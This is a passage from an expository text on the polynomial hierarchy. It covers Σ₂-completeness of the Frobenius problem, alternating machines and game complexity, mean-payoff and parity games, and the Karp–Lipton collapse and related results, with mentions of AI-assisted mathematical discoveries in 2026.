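- 45 = 5 × 9
- 46 = 2 × 20 + 6
- 47 = 20 + 3 × 9
- 48 = 8 × 6
- 49 = 2 × 20 + 9

An algorithm by Ravi Kannan finds the Frobenius number in polynomial time for any fixed number of denominations. Deciding whether the Frobenius number is at least k is Σ₂-complete when the number of denominations is unlimited. Shunichi Matsubara stated this in a 2016 preprint, but other researchers found the proof hard to verify. Rothvoss published a clear version of the proof in August 2026. He used OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol to work out Matsubara's argument, wrote the text himself and takes no credit for the idea.

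The proof translates a matching problem into a problem about coins. The input has three groups of n elements each and two lists of triples, M₁ and M₂. Each triple has one element from each group. The claim is that for every selection S₁ from M₁ there is a selection S₂ from M₂ such that S₁ and S₂ together form a perfect matching, meaning that their triples contain every element exactly once. Deciding whether such a claim is true is Π₂-complete.

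Amounts are written in base n + 1, with a digit position for each element, a marker position for each triple in M₁, and a leading position that counts coins. Every coin belongs to a triple and has a 1 in the leading position. It can have any digits from 0 to n in the positions of the triple's three elements, with a separate coin for each combination. Coins for triples in M₁ also have a non-zero digit in the triple's marker position.

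Here is a case with n = 2, in base 3, where S₁ consists of the triple (a₁, b₁, c₁) and S₂ of (a₂, b₂, c₂):

| | Count | Marker | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin for (a₁, b₁, c₁) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin for (a₂, b₂, c₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Amount | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The main step is to show that such an amount forces a matching. The amount has the digit n in the leading position, in all 3n element positions and in the markers of S₁. The leading digit allows at most n coins, and each coin contributes at most n to each of three element positions. Filling the 3n element positions takes all of this contribution, so the coins cannot overlap and no digit can carry over. Their triples therefore form a perfect matching, and the markers show that its triples from M₁ are exactly those in S₁.

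Conversely, suppose every S₁ has a matching S₂. In any amount with leading digit n, the non-zero markers determine an S₁, and the coins for the triples in the resulting matching have the right digits to pay it. Adding copies of the smallest coin pays all larger amounts. So the matching claim is true exactly when every amount from k upwards can be paid, where k is the digit n followed by zeros. The opposite claim, that the Frobenius number is at least k, is then Σ₂-complete.

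### Problems with three quantifiers

In learning theory, VC dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is, and its definition has three quantifiers. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them positive or negative, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For intervals on a line it is 2, because an interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one.

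The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is at least d if there are d points such that for every labelling of them there is a classifier in the class that produces it. Marcus Schaefer proved that deciding this is Σ₃-complete if the input describes the class by a circuit that computes the label a given classifier assigns to a given point. As with truth tables and formula minimisation, a longer input makes the problem easier. Producing every labelling of d points takes at least 2ᵈ classifiers, so if the input lists every classifier in the class, d is at most the logarithm of the list's length.

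Schaefer and Umans also compiled the standard list of complete problems for the second level and above. Grüne and Wulf note that few of its Σ₂ entries concern attacker and defender problems in optimisation. Entries for the third level are even rarer, but Dorfer (2026) added a natural one. It concerns pairings of linked nodes in a graph that leave only one node over. A flip changes the pairing by matching the leftover node with a neighbour, whose old partner is then left over.

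The diameter is at most k if for every two pairings there is a sequence of at most k flips from one to the other, and deciding this is Π₂-complete. The radius is at most k if there is a central pairing from which every other pairing can be reached by a sequence of at most k flips. This definition adds a "there is" in front, and the problem is Σ₃-complete.

### What keeps a problem below the second level

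A problem rises to Σ₂ when there are exponentially many choices, each choice faces its own exponentially large set of challenges, and no shortcut replaces those challenges. In *A Note on the Complexity of Directed Clique*, Gutowski and Rams (2026) give an example whose complexity depends on whether a number t is fixed or part of the input. The task is to order the nodes of a directed graph so that the arrows pointing backwards contain no clique of more than t nodes. For each fixed t of 3 or more, a checker can test all sets of t + 1 nodes and the problem is NP-complete, but it is Σ₂-complete when t is part of the input.

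Other problems lie between the first two levels. Δ₂ is the class of problems that an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle. Θ₂ is the smaller class for which the algorithm can fix all its queries in advance. Both classes contain NP and coNP and are contained in both Σ₂ and Π₂.

Bu and Tao (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, found several such problems in the division of indivisible items. The task is to decide whether some allocation is both efficient and envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers another person's share. If "efficient" means that the total value is as high as possible, an algorithm can find the maximum by binary search with the oracle, then ask whether an envy-free allocation reaches it. The algorithm only has to compare allocations with this maximum, not with each other, so the problem is in Δ₂. If each additional item adds only a small whole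 number to a person's value, there are few possible totals, so the algorithm can ask about all of them in advance. The problem is then Θ₂-complete, even for two people.

Deciding whether an efficient, envy-free allocation exists is harder when efficiency means Pareto optimality, a weaker requirement. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no other allocation is better for someone and worse for nobody. Two allocations may be incomparable, so no single number can rank all the allocations, and the problem is Σ₂-complete in general. But when there are two people and each values a share at the sum of its items' values, the problem is in NP, even though checking whether a given allocation is Pareto-optimal is coNP-hard. Envy-free then means that both people receive at least half of the total by their own valuation. Any Pareto improvement preserves this, so an efficient envy-free allocation exists whenever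 an envy-free one does.

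## Deciding who wins a game

The interdiction contests above have a number of turns that is usually fixed in advance. In most board games the number of turns grows with the board, and the claim that the first player can force a win has one quantifier for each move:

∃m₁ ∀m₂ ∃m₃ ∀m₄ … W(p, m₁, m₂, …, mₖ) = 1.

Here p is the starting position, and W is a checker that plays out the moves m₁ to mₖ and outputs 1 if the first player has won. An illegal move counts as a loss for whoever makes it. The claim is that the first player has a first move such that, for every reply, they have a next move, and so on until the game ends with the first player winning. The number of moves k may depend on p, so such claims need not fit into any fixed level of the hierarchy.

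### Machines that alternate

The guesses of a nondeterministic machine play the part of "there is". Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981), in *Alternation*, added the counterpart for "for every". In their alternating Turing machine, every state is existential, universal, accepting or rejecting. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine, with its state, the contents of its tapes and the positions of its heads. Existential and universal configurations can have several successors, and each configuration gets a label by these rules:

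- An accepting configuration has label 1 and a rejecting one has label 0.
- An existential configuration has label 1 if at least one successor has label 1.
- A universal configuration has label 1 if all its successors have label 1.

The machine accepts if its starting configuration has label 1. Polynomial-time machines with only existential states solve exactly the problems in NP, and those with only universal states solve exactly the problems in coNP. Polynomial-time machines that start in an existential state and switch between existential and universal states at most k − 1 times solve exactly the problems in Σₖ.

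A game called generalized geography provides a small tree to evaluate. Two players take turns moving a token along the arrows of a directed graph, never to a node that the token has already visited, and a player who cannot move loses. (In the original word game, each place name has to start with the last letter of the one before.) Suppose the token starts at s and the arrows are s→a, s→b, a→c, a→d, b→d and d→c. The first player's turns are existential and the second player's are universal. Working upwards from the finished games gives these labels:

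| Path so far | To move | Labels of the successors | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, a, c | first | none, first player loses | 0 |
| s, a, d, c | second | none, second player loses | 1 |
| s, a, d | first | 1 | 1 |
| s, a | second | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| s, b, d, c | second | none, second player loses | 1 |
| s, b, d | first | 1 | 1 |
| s, b | second | 1 | 1 |
| s | first | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The first player wins by moving to b. Moving to a would lose, because the second player could answer with c.

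### Alternating time equals memory

Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines solve in polynomial time exactly the problems in PSPACE. One half of the proof uses an algorithm that evaluates the tree depth first, one branch at a time, like the nested loops for quantified formulas. A path of T steps can contain T configurations with up to T symbols each, so storing the whole path could take about T² memory. The algorithm stores only the current configuration and the list of choices that led to it, and replays the choices from the start whenever it has to back up. Replaying takes extra time, but the memory stays proportional to T, even if the tree has 2ᵀ leaves.

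For the other half, take an algorithm that uses S cells of memory. It has at most cˢ configurations for some constant c, so if it accepts, it can do so within cˢ steps. A record of the run would be far too long to write down in polynomial time, so the alternating machine instead runs a game about the claim "configuration A leads to configuration B in at most t steps". At the start, A is the initial configuration, B is an accepting configuration that the first player chooses, and t is cˢ.

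1. The first player names a configuration M that is supposed to come halfway.
2. The second player picks one half to check, either from A to M or from M to B, with t/2 steps allowed.
3. The game continues with that half. When t reaches 1, a direct check shows whether B equals A or follows from it in one step.

If the claim is true, the first player can name the real midpoint, which makes both halves true. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint M the first player names, and the second player picks that half. The first player can therefore force a win exactly when the algorithm accepts.

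Every round halves t, so the number of rounds is proportional to S. Naming a midpoint takes about S steps, so the whole game takes on the order of S² steps. If a configuration has 100 bits, a run of up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps becomes a game of 100 rounds, in which the first player names 100 midpoints, or 10,000 bits in total. Proposals for debate between AI systems reduce the judge's work in the same way, because the judge follows only one line of the game.

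This half also works if the original algorithm is nondeterministic, meaning that it can guess, because the game stays the same. Evaluating the game depth first takes about S² memory, which gives Walter Savitch's 1970 theorem that any problem solvable in polynomial memory with guessing is also solvable in polynomial memory without it.

### Why geography is PSPACE-complete

A game of geography on n nodes ends after fewer than n moves, so the depth-first algorithm puts the problem in PSPACE. The winner from a node depends on where the token has been, so we can't simplify the search by working out a single winner for each node. If we add an arrow from c to a in the example, the second player is still stuck after s, a, d, c. But after s, b, d, c, the second player can move to a, and the first player loses because both arrows from a lead to visited nodes. With the added arrow, the second player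 wins the whole game. A position consists of a node and a set of visited nodes, and n nodes have 2ⁿ subsets.

Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that geography is PSPACE-complete. The proof translates a QBF into a graph. The translation only needs to handle formulas whose quantifiers alternate one variable at a time, starting and ending with ∃, and whose inner part is an AND of clauses.

Each variable x becomes a diamond. The top node has arrows to two side nodes, "x = 1" and "x = 0". Both side nodes have arrows to a bottom node, which leads to the top of the next diamond. Getting from one top node to the next takes three moves, so the players take turns choosing a side, and their choices set the variables.

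The last bottom node leads to a node where the second player picks a clause that they claim is false. The first player has to answer with a true literal from it. The arrow for the literal x goes to the side node "x = 0", and the arrow for NOT x goes to "x = 1". If the literal is true, the token has not visited that node yet, so the first player can move there. The second player is then stuck, because the only arrow out leads to the bottom of the diamond, which the token has already visited. If every literal in the clause is false, all the arrows lead to visited nodes and the first player is stuck. The first player can therefore force a win exactly when the QBF is true.

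### Chess and exponential time

Chess pieces can return to earlier squares, so the length of a game is not limited as it is when each move uses up a node. A position on an n×n board takes about n² symbols to write down. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are up to 13^(n²) arrangements, and a forced win may take exponentially many moves. An alternating machine can play such a game in polynomial memory, but not in polynomial time.

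Alternating polynomial memory equals exponential time (EXP). To evaluate a game with exponentially many positions, a deterministic algorithm lists them all and labels those where the game is over. It then goes through the list repeatedly, applying the rules for existential and universal positions, until a pass adds no new labels. Every earlier pass adds at least one, so the total time is exponential. Positions that never get a label are not wins, since the opponent can keep the game going forever.

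Conversely, an exponentially long run of a deterministic algorithm can become a game with small positions. The run can be written as a table with a row for each time step and a column for each tape cell. In the encoding that Chandra and colleagues use, four entries in one row determine an entry in the next. The first player claims that some entry contains the accepting state and names the four entries that would produce it. The second player picks one of those four, and the first player has to justify it in the same way, until they reach the first row, which the input determines. If a claimed entry is false, at least one of the four named to justify it is also false, so the second player can trace the error back to the first row by picking a false entry each time. For a run of 2ⁿ steps the game may last 2ⁿ rounds, but the machine only has to store a row number, a column number and a symbol.

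Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that n×n chess is complete for EXP, if the number of pieces grows with the board and no rule ends long games in a draw. Chandra and colleagues mention similar results for other two-person games. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows, without relying on a conjecture, that EXP contains problems outside P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide who wins generalized chess. Nobody has proved the same for geography, because P could still equal PSPACE.

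The rules for draws can lower the complexity of deciding who wins. If a game is drawn after some polynomial number of moves without a capture or a pawn move, as in the fifty-move rule of ordinary chess, then the whole game has polynomial length, because captures and pawn moves can only happen polynomially often. Deciding who wins is then in PSPACE.

### When alternation is cheap

A mate-in-three chess problem has five alternating quantifiers, three for White and two for Black. With about 30 moves per position, there are roughly 30⁵, or 24 million, lines of play, which a computer can search quickly. A written solution is much shorter because it gives only one White move at each turn, though it must cover every Black reply, which makes 30 × 30 = 900 lines.

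Larger boards do not change this much. An n×n board has at most n² pieces, and each has at most about 4n moves, so a position allows at most about 4n³ moves. Five moves give about 1,000 n¹⁵ lines. Checking them all is very slow in practice but takes polynomial time, and the same is true of mate in any other fixed number of moves. The problem stays in P because the number of bits needed to name a move is only proportional to log n. Clique interdiction has only one attack and one reply, but each can consist of many nodes, and two moves of 100 bits each already allow 2²⁰⁰ lines.

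| Number of moves | Bits per move | Class |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | proportional to log n | P |
| fixed number k, "there is" first | polynomial | Σₖ |
| polynomial | polynomial, or just one | PSPACE |
| unlimited, with positions of polynomial size | polynomial | EXP |
| unlimited, with every position listed in the input | proportional to log n | P |

These are upper bounds, and each of the middle three classes has games that are complete for it. The last row covers games that a player wins by reaching a target. If the input lists all the positions, the repeated labelling takes polynomial time, however long the game lasts.

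### Games that never end

Labelling backwards from finished games doesn't work if games never finish. In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token around a directed graph forever. Each node belongs to one player, who chooses which arrow the token follows from there, and each arrow has a number. One player tries to maximize the long-run average of these numbers and the other tries to minimize it. The claim that the average is at least t would have infinitely many quantifiers if written move by move.

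In a mean-payoff game, both players have optimal strategies that pick one arrow at each of their nodes and never change it. This theorem goes back to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski and is central to *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026). Once both players have fixed their arrows, the token runs into a cycle and stays there, and the outcome is the average on that cycle.

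Suppose the maximiser owns node A and the minimiser owns node B, with these arrows:

| Arrow | Number |
|---|---|
| A→A | 1 |
| A→B | 4 |
| B→A | 0 |
| B→B | 3 |

If the maximiser fixes A→B, the minimiser can choose between the cycle through both nodes, with an average of 2, and the loop at B, with an average of 3, so the outcome is at least 2. If the minimiser fixes B→A, the maximiser can choose between the loop at A, with an average of 1, and the cycle through both nodes, so the outcome is at most 2. The value of the game is therefore 2, whichever player announces a strategy first. This means that "there is" and "for every" can be exchanged here without changing the claim, which is not usually the case.

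A fixed strategy, which is a list with one arrow per node, is also a certificate. Once it is fixed, only the opponent has choices left, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find the opponent's best reply by finding a reachable cycle with the best average. Deciding whether the value is at least t is therefore in NP, with the maximiser's strategy as the certificate, and in coNP, with the minimiser's.

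Parity games have the same property. Each node has a whole-number priority, and the first player wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. A parity game with n nodes becomes a mean-payoff game if every arrow out of a node with priority p gets the number (−n)ᵖ. The highest priority on a cycle then outweighs all the others, so the cycle's average is positive exactly when that priority is even. Engineers use parity games to check whether a system meets a specification in the modal μ-calculus, a logic for describing behaviour over time.

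### From certificates to fast algorithms

Short certificates for both answers did not immediately lead to a fast algorithm. The best methods for mean-payoff games either took time that grew with the size of the numbers, or used random choices and took subexponential time. The first kind helps little with parity games, because translating them into mean-payoff games produces numbers as large as nᵖ. In 2017 Cristian Calude and colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games, meaning that the exponent of the running time grows only like a power of log n. For n = 1,000, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

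Quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games came later, in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts (Fortnow 2026, *Open No More*). The manuscripts also included quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic mean-payoff games, in which chance makes some of the moves, and for games that combine mean payoffs with parity conditions. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, independently obtained a quasipolynomial algorithm for stochastic games by a more general method.

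Their method starts from a guess at the value of every position. Each round of updating replaces a position's value with the best neighbouring value for the player to move, or with the average of the neighbouring values if chance moves. If later payoffs are slightly discounted, each round shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses, and only the true values are left unchanged. Repeated updating always approaches the true values but can take exponentially many rounds.

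Soleymani and Farina instead keep a range for each position that is certain to contain the true value, and cut an eighth off every range in each round. The hard part is knowing which end is safe to cut. To decide, they solve smaller problems with half the positions and combine many of the answers by majority vote. Each answer is reliable only for values extremely close to an end. For d positions and accuracy ε, the running time is log(1/ε) to a power of order log² d. OpenAI's algorithms rely on the fact that raising the values of some positions never lowers those of others, but this one does not need that assumption.

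Dorfman and Zwick, writing in the same month, still called a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games a major open problem. They showed that, up to polynomial factors, optimal strategies are no easier to find when all the values are known. Even knowing one player's optimal strategy does not help in finding the other's. A best reply to that strategy is easy to compute, but it may do badly if the opponent switches strategies.

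*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among November's advances. Mean-payoff and parity games translate into stochastic games in polynomial time, so the algorithm puts them in P as well, along with the strategy-finding problems that Dorfman and Zwick had proved equally hard.

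## Small circuits for satisfiability, and other assumptions that would collapse the hierarchy

The hardness results for formulas, networks and coins all show that these problems have no certificates unless the hierarchy collapses. Several assumptions that seem weaker than a collapse would imply one. The simplest is that the two classes at a single level are equal.

### How one equality pulls down every higher level

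Suppose NP = coNP, so that every unsatisfiable formula has a certificate. Whether a short formula G is equivalent to F is a coNP question, so a yes answer would also have a certificate w. The claim "there is a short G that agrees with F on every assignment" then becomes "there are a short G and a string w such that w certifies the agreement". G and w can be combined into one string, so formula minimisation would be in NP.

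The same merger works at any level. Suppose Σₖ = Πₖ and take a claim with k + 1 blocks:

∃u₁ ∀u₂ ∃u₃ … V(x, u₁, …, uₖ₊₁) = 1.

Suppose Σₖ = Πₖ. A Σₖ₊₁ claim about x starts with ∃u₁, and for a fixed u₁ the rest is a Πₖ claim about x and u₁. That Πₖ claim is equivalent to a Σₖ claim, which starts with ∃w₁. The whole claim then starts with ∃u₁ ∃w₁, and merging these two blocks leaves k blocks. So Σₖ₊₁ = Σₖ, and negating every claim gives Πₖ₊₁ = Πₖ. The two classes of level k + 1 are therefore equal, so the same argument applies to each higher level, and the whole hierarchy equals Σₖ.

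If P = NP, a fast algorithm for satisfiability also decides unsatisfiability, so P = NP = coNP. The whole hierarchy then collapses to P, because the algorithm can replace the innermost quantifier, then the next one, and so on outwards. Each replacement can raise the running time to some power. If each one squares it, five replacements turn n steps into n³², which is still polynomial, but n replacements turn them into n^(2ⁿ). The argument therefore works for every fixed level, but not for games or formulas with no fixed limit on the number of quantifier blocks, and nobody has derived P = PSPACE from P = NP.

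The hierarchy would also collapse if PH as a whole had a complete problem. That problem would belong to some level Σₖ, and every other problem in PH would reduce to it in polynomial time, so all of PH would lie in Σₖ. PSPACE has complete problems, so PH = PSPACE would collapse the hierarchy.

### The Karp–Lipton theorem

Unlike an algorithm, a circuit handles inputs of only one length. Satisfiability has small circuits if, for every n, some circuit of size polynomial in n decides all formulas of length n. If P = NP, such circuits exist, because a polynomial-size circuit can simulate a polynomial-time algorithm on inputs of a given length. The converse is open. Small circuits could exist without any quick way to find them, and the circuit for length 1,000 could have nothing in common with the one for length 1,001. The class of problems with small circuits is called P/poly, and the assumption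 that satisfiability is one of them is written NP ⊆ P/poly.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the hierarchy collapses if satisfiability has small circuits. *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026) recounts that they credited Michael Sipser with the collapse to the second level.

The proof first turns a circuit that decides satisfiability into one that finds satisfying assignments. This step is called self-reduction, because it answers a question about a formula by asking the same question about simpler versions of it. Take

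(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c) AND (NOT a OR NOT c).

1. Set a = 0. The formula reduces to b, the deciding circuit answers yes, and a stays at 0.
2. Set b = 0 as well. The formula is now false, the circuit answers no, and b has to be 1.
3. Set c = 0. The formula is true, the circuit answers yes, and c stays at 0.

The result is the satisfying assignment a = 0, b = 1, c = 0. A formula with m variables takes m questions, so m copies of the deciding circuit, connected in sequence with a little wiring, form a search circuit of polynomial size.

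Now take any Π₂ claim, ∀u ∃v V(x, u, v) = 1. For a particular x and u, "there is a v" is an NP question, and Cook's translation turns it into a satisfiability question about some formula ψ(x, u). A search circuit R that receives this formula returns a satisfying assignment if there is one, and part of that assignment is a valid response v. The response function, whose table has 2³⁰⁰ entries for challenges of 300 bits, now has a description of polynomial length. *Separating Circuits* (2021) sets out the resulting claim in this form:

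∃R ∀u V(x, u, R(ψ(x, u))) = 1,

where R ranges over circuits up to a certain polynomial size and R(ψ(x, u)) is the response contained in the circuit's output.

The new claim is true exactly when the old one is. If every challenge has a response, a correct search circuit finds one each time. If some challenge u has no response, every circuit fails on u, because V rejects whatever the circuit outputs. Since V checks each response, there is no need to confirm that R is a correct search circuit in general.

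The statement now has the form "there is, for every" instead of "for every, there is", so Π₂ lies in Σ₂. Negation gives the reverse inclusion, and the merging argument then collapses the whole hierarchy to Σ₂. This argument does not collapse it to P, because the circuit must still be guessed and the test must still be checked for all u.

### Two advocates who submit one string each

The collapse goes further than Σ₂, to a class called S₂P. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich, 2025) describes this class as a contest between two all-powerful provers before a polynomial-time judge. One prover argues for yes and the other for no, and each submits a single string without seeing the other's. The prover arguing for the correct answer has a string that wins against every string the other could submit.

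The definition of S₂P requires that, in a grid with a row for each yes-string and a column for each no-string, either some row is all wins for yes or some column is all wins for no. This is a strict requirement, because most grids have neither, including the small grid for "x differs from y". It makes the order of the quantifiers irrelevant, so S₂P is contained in both Σ₂ and Π₂. S₂P also contains Δ₂, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle.

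If satisfiability has small circuits, every problem in PH has the form ∃u ∀v V(x, u, v) = 1. Samik Sengupta used this to show that PH collapses to S₂P. In the argument, the yes-advocate submits u, and the no-advocate submits a search circuit. The judge runs the circuit to look for a v that defeats u, and decides for no only if it finds one. If the claim is true, the yes-advocate can submit a u that no v defeats, so no circuit can find one. If the claim is false, every u is defeated by some v, and a correct search circuit finds such a v for any u.

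Jin-Yi Cai later proved that a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can settle any such contest without error. The algorithm keeps a list of no-strings, empty at the start, and repeats these steps:

1. Ask the oracle whether any yes-string beats everything on the list. If none does, the yes-advocate has no unbeatable string, and the answer is no.
2. Otherwise, draw a random sample of the yes-strings that beat the whole list, which is possible with the oracle's help. Ask whether one no-string beats the entire sample. If none does, the answer is yes.
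3. Otherwise, add that no-string to the list.

Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the sample has 120 members. A no-string that beats fewer than half of the surviving yes-strings has a chance of at most 2⁻¹²⁰ of beating the whole sample. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ no-strings, so the chance that any such string beats the whole sample is at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Almost every round therefore eliminates at least half of the survivors, and about a hundred rounds are enough. An unlucky sample can make the procedure take longer, but it can't make the answer wrong.

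Cai's bound places S₂P inside ZPP with an NP oracle. Johannes Köbler and Osamu Watanabe had already collapsed the hierarchy to that larger class. *Open Questions in the Theory of Semifeasible Computation* points out that Cai's bound therefore made Sengupta's collapse the stronger of the two.

More recent collapses use the fact that a circuit for satisfiability depends only on the formula's length. In the class O₂P, each advocate must use the same winning string for all inputs of a given length on which that side is right. By 2026 there were three smallest known classes to which the hierarchy would collapse, and none was known to contain another. Hirsch and Volkovich found a class inside all three. In their model, a generator receives only the input's length and computes an advice string using an oracle, a tester certifies the string, and an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm applies it to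 the input.

### A lower bound that holds either way

In 1982, Ravi Kannan used the Karp–Lipton theorem to prove, without any unproven assumption, that for every fixed k, Σ₂ contains a problem that circuits of size nᵏ cannot decide.

The proof first finds such a problem somewhere in the hierarchy. Circuits of a somewhat larger size compute functions that no circuit of size nᵏ computes. Among these larger circuits, take the first in alphabetical order that differs from every circuit of size nᵏ on at least one input. The problem is to decide whether this circuit outputs 1. A fixed number of quantifiers can express "first", "every circuit" and "at least one input", and Kannan's problem is in Σ₄. There are then two possibilities:

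- If satisfiability has no small circuits, no exponent k is large enough for it, and satisfiability is itself a problem in Σ₂ of the required kind.
- If satisfiability has small circuits, the hierarchy collapses to Σ₂, which then contains Kannan's problem from the fourth level.

The order of the quantifiers matters in the theorem too. For each k there is a hard problem, but the problem may change with k, and each of these problems could have circuits of some larger polynomial size. A single problem that is hard for every k would show that Σ₂ is not contained in P/poly, which nobody has proved. Gajulapalli and colleagues describe the corresponding statement as elusive even for NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP.

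The proof also doesn't identify the hard problem, because that depends on which case holds. Later work gave explicit hard problems in Σ₂. For S₂P, the two-case argument showed that some problem needs circuits of size n², say, but until recently nobody could prove more than a linear lower bound for any particular problem in the class.

The argument fails for O₂P. Every problem in O₂P has small circuits, because a circuit can have the two winning strings for its input length built in. If O₂P contained NP, satisfiability would therefore have small circuits and the hierarchy would collapse. Gajulapalli and colleagues instead proved the lower bound for O₂P using a problem called range avoidance. The input is a circuit with more output bits than input bits, and the task is to find a string that it never outputs. Suppose a circuit takes the 1,000-bit description of a smaller circuit and outputs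 that circuit's values on its first 1,001 inputs. At least half of all 1,001-bit strings never appear as outputs, and any missing string is the beginning of a truth table that no circuit with a description that short computes. This gives an explicit hard problem in O₂P for every k.

### If one more question never helped

If the Boolean hierarchy collapsed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse too. The Boolean hierarchy consists of problems that combine a fixed number of NP questions. Its first level, BH(1), is NP. A typical problem at the second level, BH(2), is to decide whether one formula F₁ is satisfiable and another formula F₂ is not. Deciding whether a graph's largest independent set has exactly k points is also in BH(2). All levels of the Boolean hierarchy lie inside Δ₂, far below Σ₃ or Σ₄.

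Jim Kadin proved in 1988 that if the Boolean hierarchy collapses, so does the polynomial hierarchy. Chang and Kadin (1993), in *The Boolean Hierarchy and the Polynomial Hierarchy*, sharpened the result. Their simplest case assumes that BH(2) is equal to the class of its complements. There is then a fast translation of each pair (F₁, F₂) into a pair (G₁, G₂) such that

F₁ is satisfiable and F₂ is unsatisfiable ⇔ G₁ is unsatisfiable or G₂ is satisfiable.

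A satisfying assignment for G₂ makes the "or" on the right side true, so both halves of the "and" on the left side must be true, and F₂ is therefore unsatisfiable. We call an unsatisfiable formula F₂ easy if some F₁ of at most the same length leads to a satisfiable G₂, and hard if none does. An easy formula has a certificate of unsatisfiability, consisting of F₁ and the satisfying assignment for G₂.

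A hard formula is useful in a different way. Put a hard F₂ into the equivalence. "F₂ is unsatisfiable" is then true and "G₂ is satisfiable" is false, which leaves

F₁ is satisfiable ⇔ G₁ is unsatisfiable.

So F₁ is unsatisfiable exactly when G₁ is satisfiable, and a satisfying assignment for G₁ certifies that F₁ is unsatisfiable. One hard formula of length m provides certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas up to that length. If no formula of length m is hard, every unsatisfiable formula of length m is easy and has a certificate.

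The only missing information is whether a hard formula of a given length exists. Given this bit, a machine with an NP oracle can guess the hard formula if there is one, confirm it with a query, and use the certificates to remove a quantifier from any Σ₃ claim. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every problem in PH with two queries to a Σ₂ oracle, one to obtain the bit and one to use it. In general, a collapse of the Boolean hierarchy to its k-th level puts PH inside the k-th level of a similar hierarchy built on Σ₂. Kadin's original version allowed a number of queries that grows like log n, and Stephen Mahaney found an error in its proof. The 1993 argument avoids the faulty step and proves a stronger result.

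If, for some fixed k, algorithms that send k + 1 questions to a satisfiability solver all at once could solve no more problems than those that send k, the Boolean hierarchy would collapse, and therefore the polynomial hierarchy would too.

### Search problems behave differently

Every collapse so far concerns yes-or-no problems. TFNP is the class of search problems in which every input has a solution and a fast checker can recognise one. Finding the prime factors of a number is an example. *Hierarchies within TFNP* (2025) gives several parts of TFNP oracles for themselves, in the way that Σ₂ gives NP an oracle for NP. Three of the resulting hierarchies collapse to their first level without any assumption:

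- PLS, whose problems ask for a solution that no small change improves
- PPA, which rests on the fact that a graph has an even number of nodes with an odd number of links, so anyone who has one such node can look for another
- LOSSY, which asks for a string that a given compression method fails to restore.

An oracle for PLS thus adds no power to PLS, whereas an oracle for NP makes NP more powerful unless NP = coNP. The proofs are delicate because a search problem can have many solutions, and an oracle may return any of them. By contrast, several calls to an oracle for PPP, a class based on the pigeonhole principle, can solve problems that a single call cannot, if algorithms treat their input only as a black box.

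If P = NP, then PH = P. Few conditional collapses of this kind are known for search problems, as Ghentiyala, Korten and Pitassi note in *Power and Limitations of TFNP Hierarchies* (ECCC, November 2026). For decision problems, such a collapse lets theorists infer that NP is hard from the assumption that the much larger class PH is hard. Those who study TFNP can seldom make that kind of inference.

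### How much support the theorems give

By the Karp–Lipton theorem, if the hierarchy is infinite, then satisfiability has no small circuits. If satisfiability has no small circuits, then P ≠ NP. None of these three statements has been proved, only the implications between them. Researchers mainly use such theorems to test a new assumption against an old one. For example, the standard reason to doubt that graph isomorphism is NP-complete is that the hierarchy would collapse if it were.

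How persuasive such a test is depends on the reasons for believing that the hierarchy is infinite. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old list of reasons for believing that P ≠ NP. One is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed. Another, which the post describes as more compelling, is that such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP. The post also discusses 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The only support for the conjecture that 3SUM takes roughly quadratic time was the failure to find a substantially faster algorithm, since no theorem shows that 3SUM is the hardest problem in a large natural class.

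By this standard, the conjecture that the hierarchy is infinite does fairly well, because an equality between any two adjacent levels would eliminate infinitely many distinctions. But surprising collapses do happen. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved that nondeterministic machines with logarithmic memory can solve the complement of every problem they solve, which collapsed the corresponding hierarchy for logarithmic memory. Another kind of evidence for the conjecture is that the polynomial hierarchy is infinite relative to a random oracle.

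### Why the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis collapses nothing

In October 2026 a long record of failure did turn out to be misleading. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed the exponential time hypothesis, the 2^(cn) lower bound for 3-SAT, in 1999. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any. For n variables and m clauses, OpenAI's running time is

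(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

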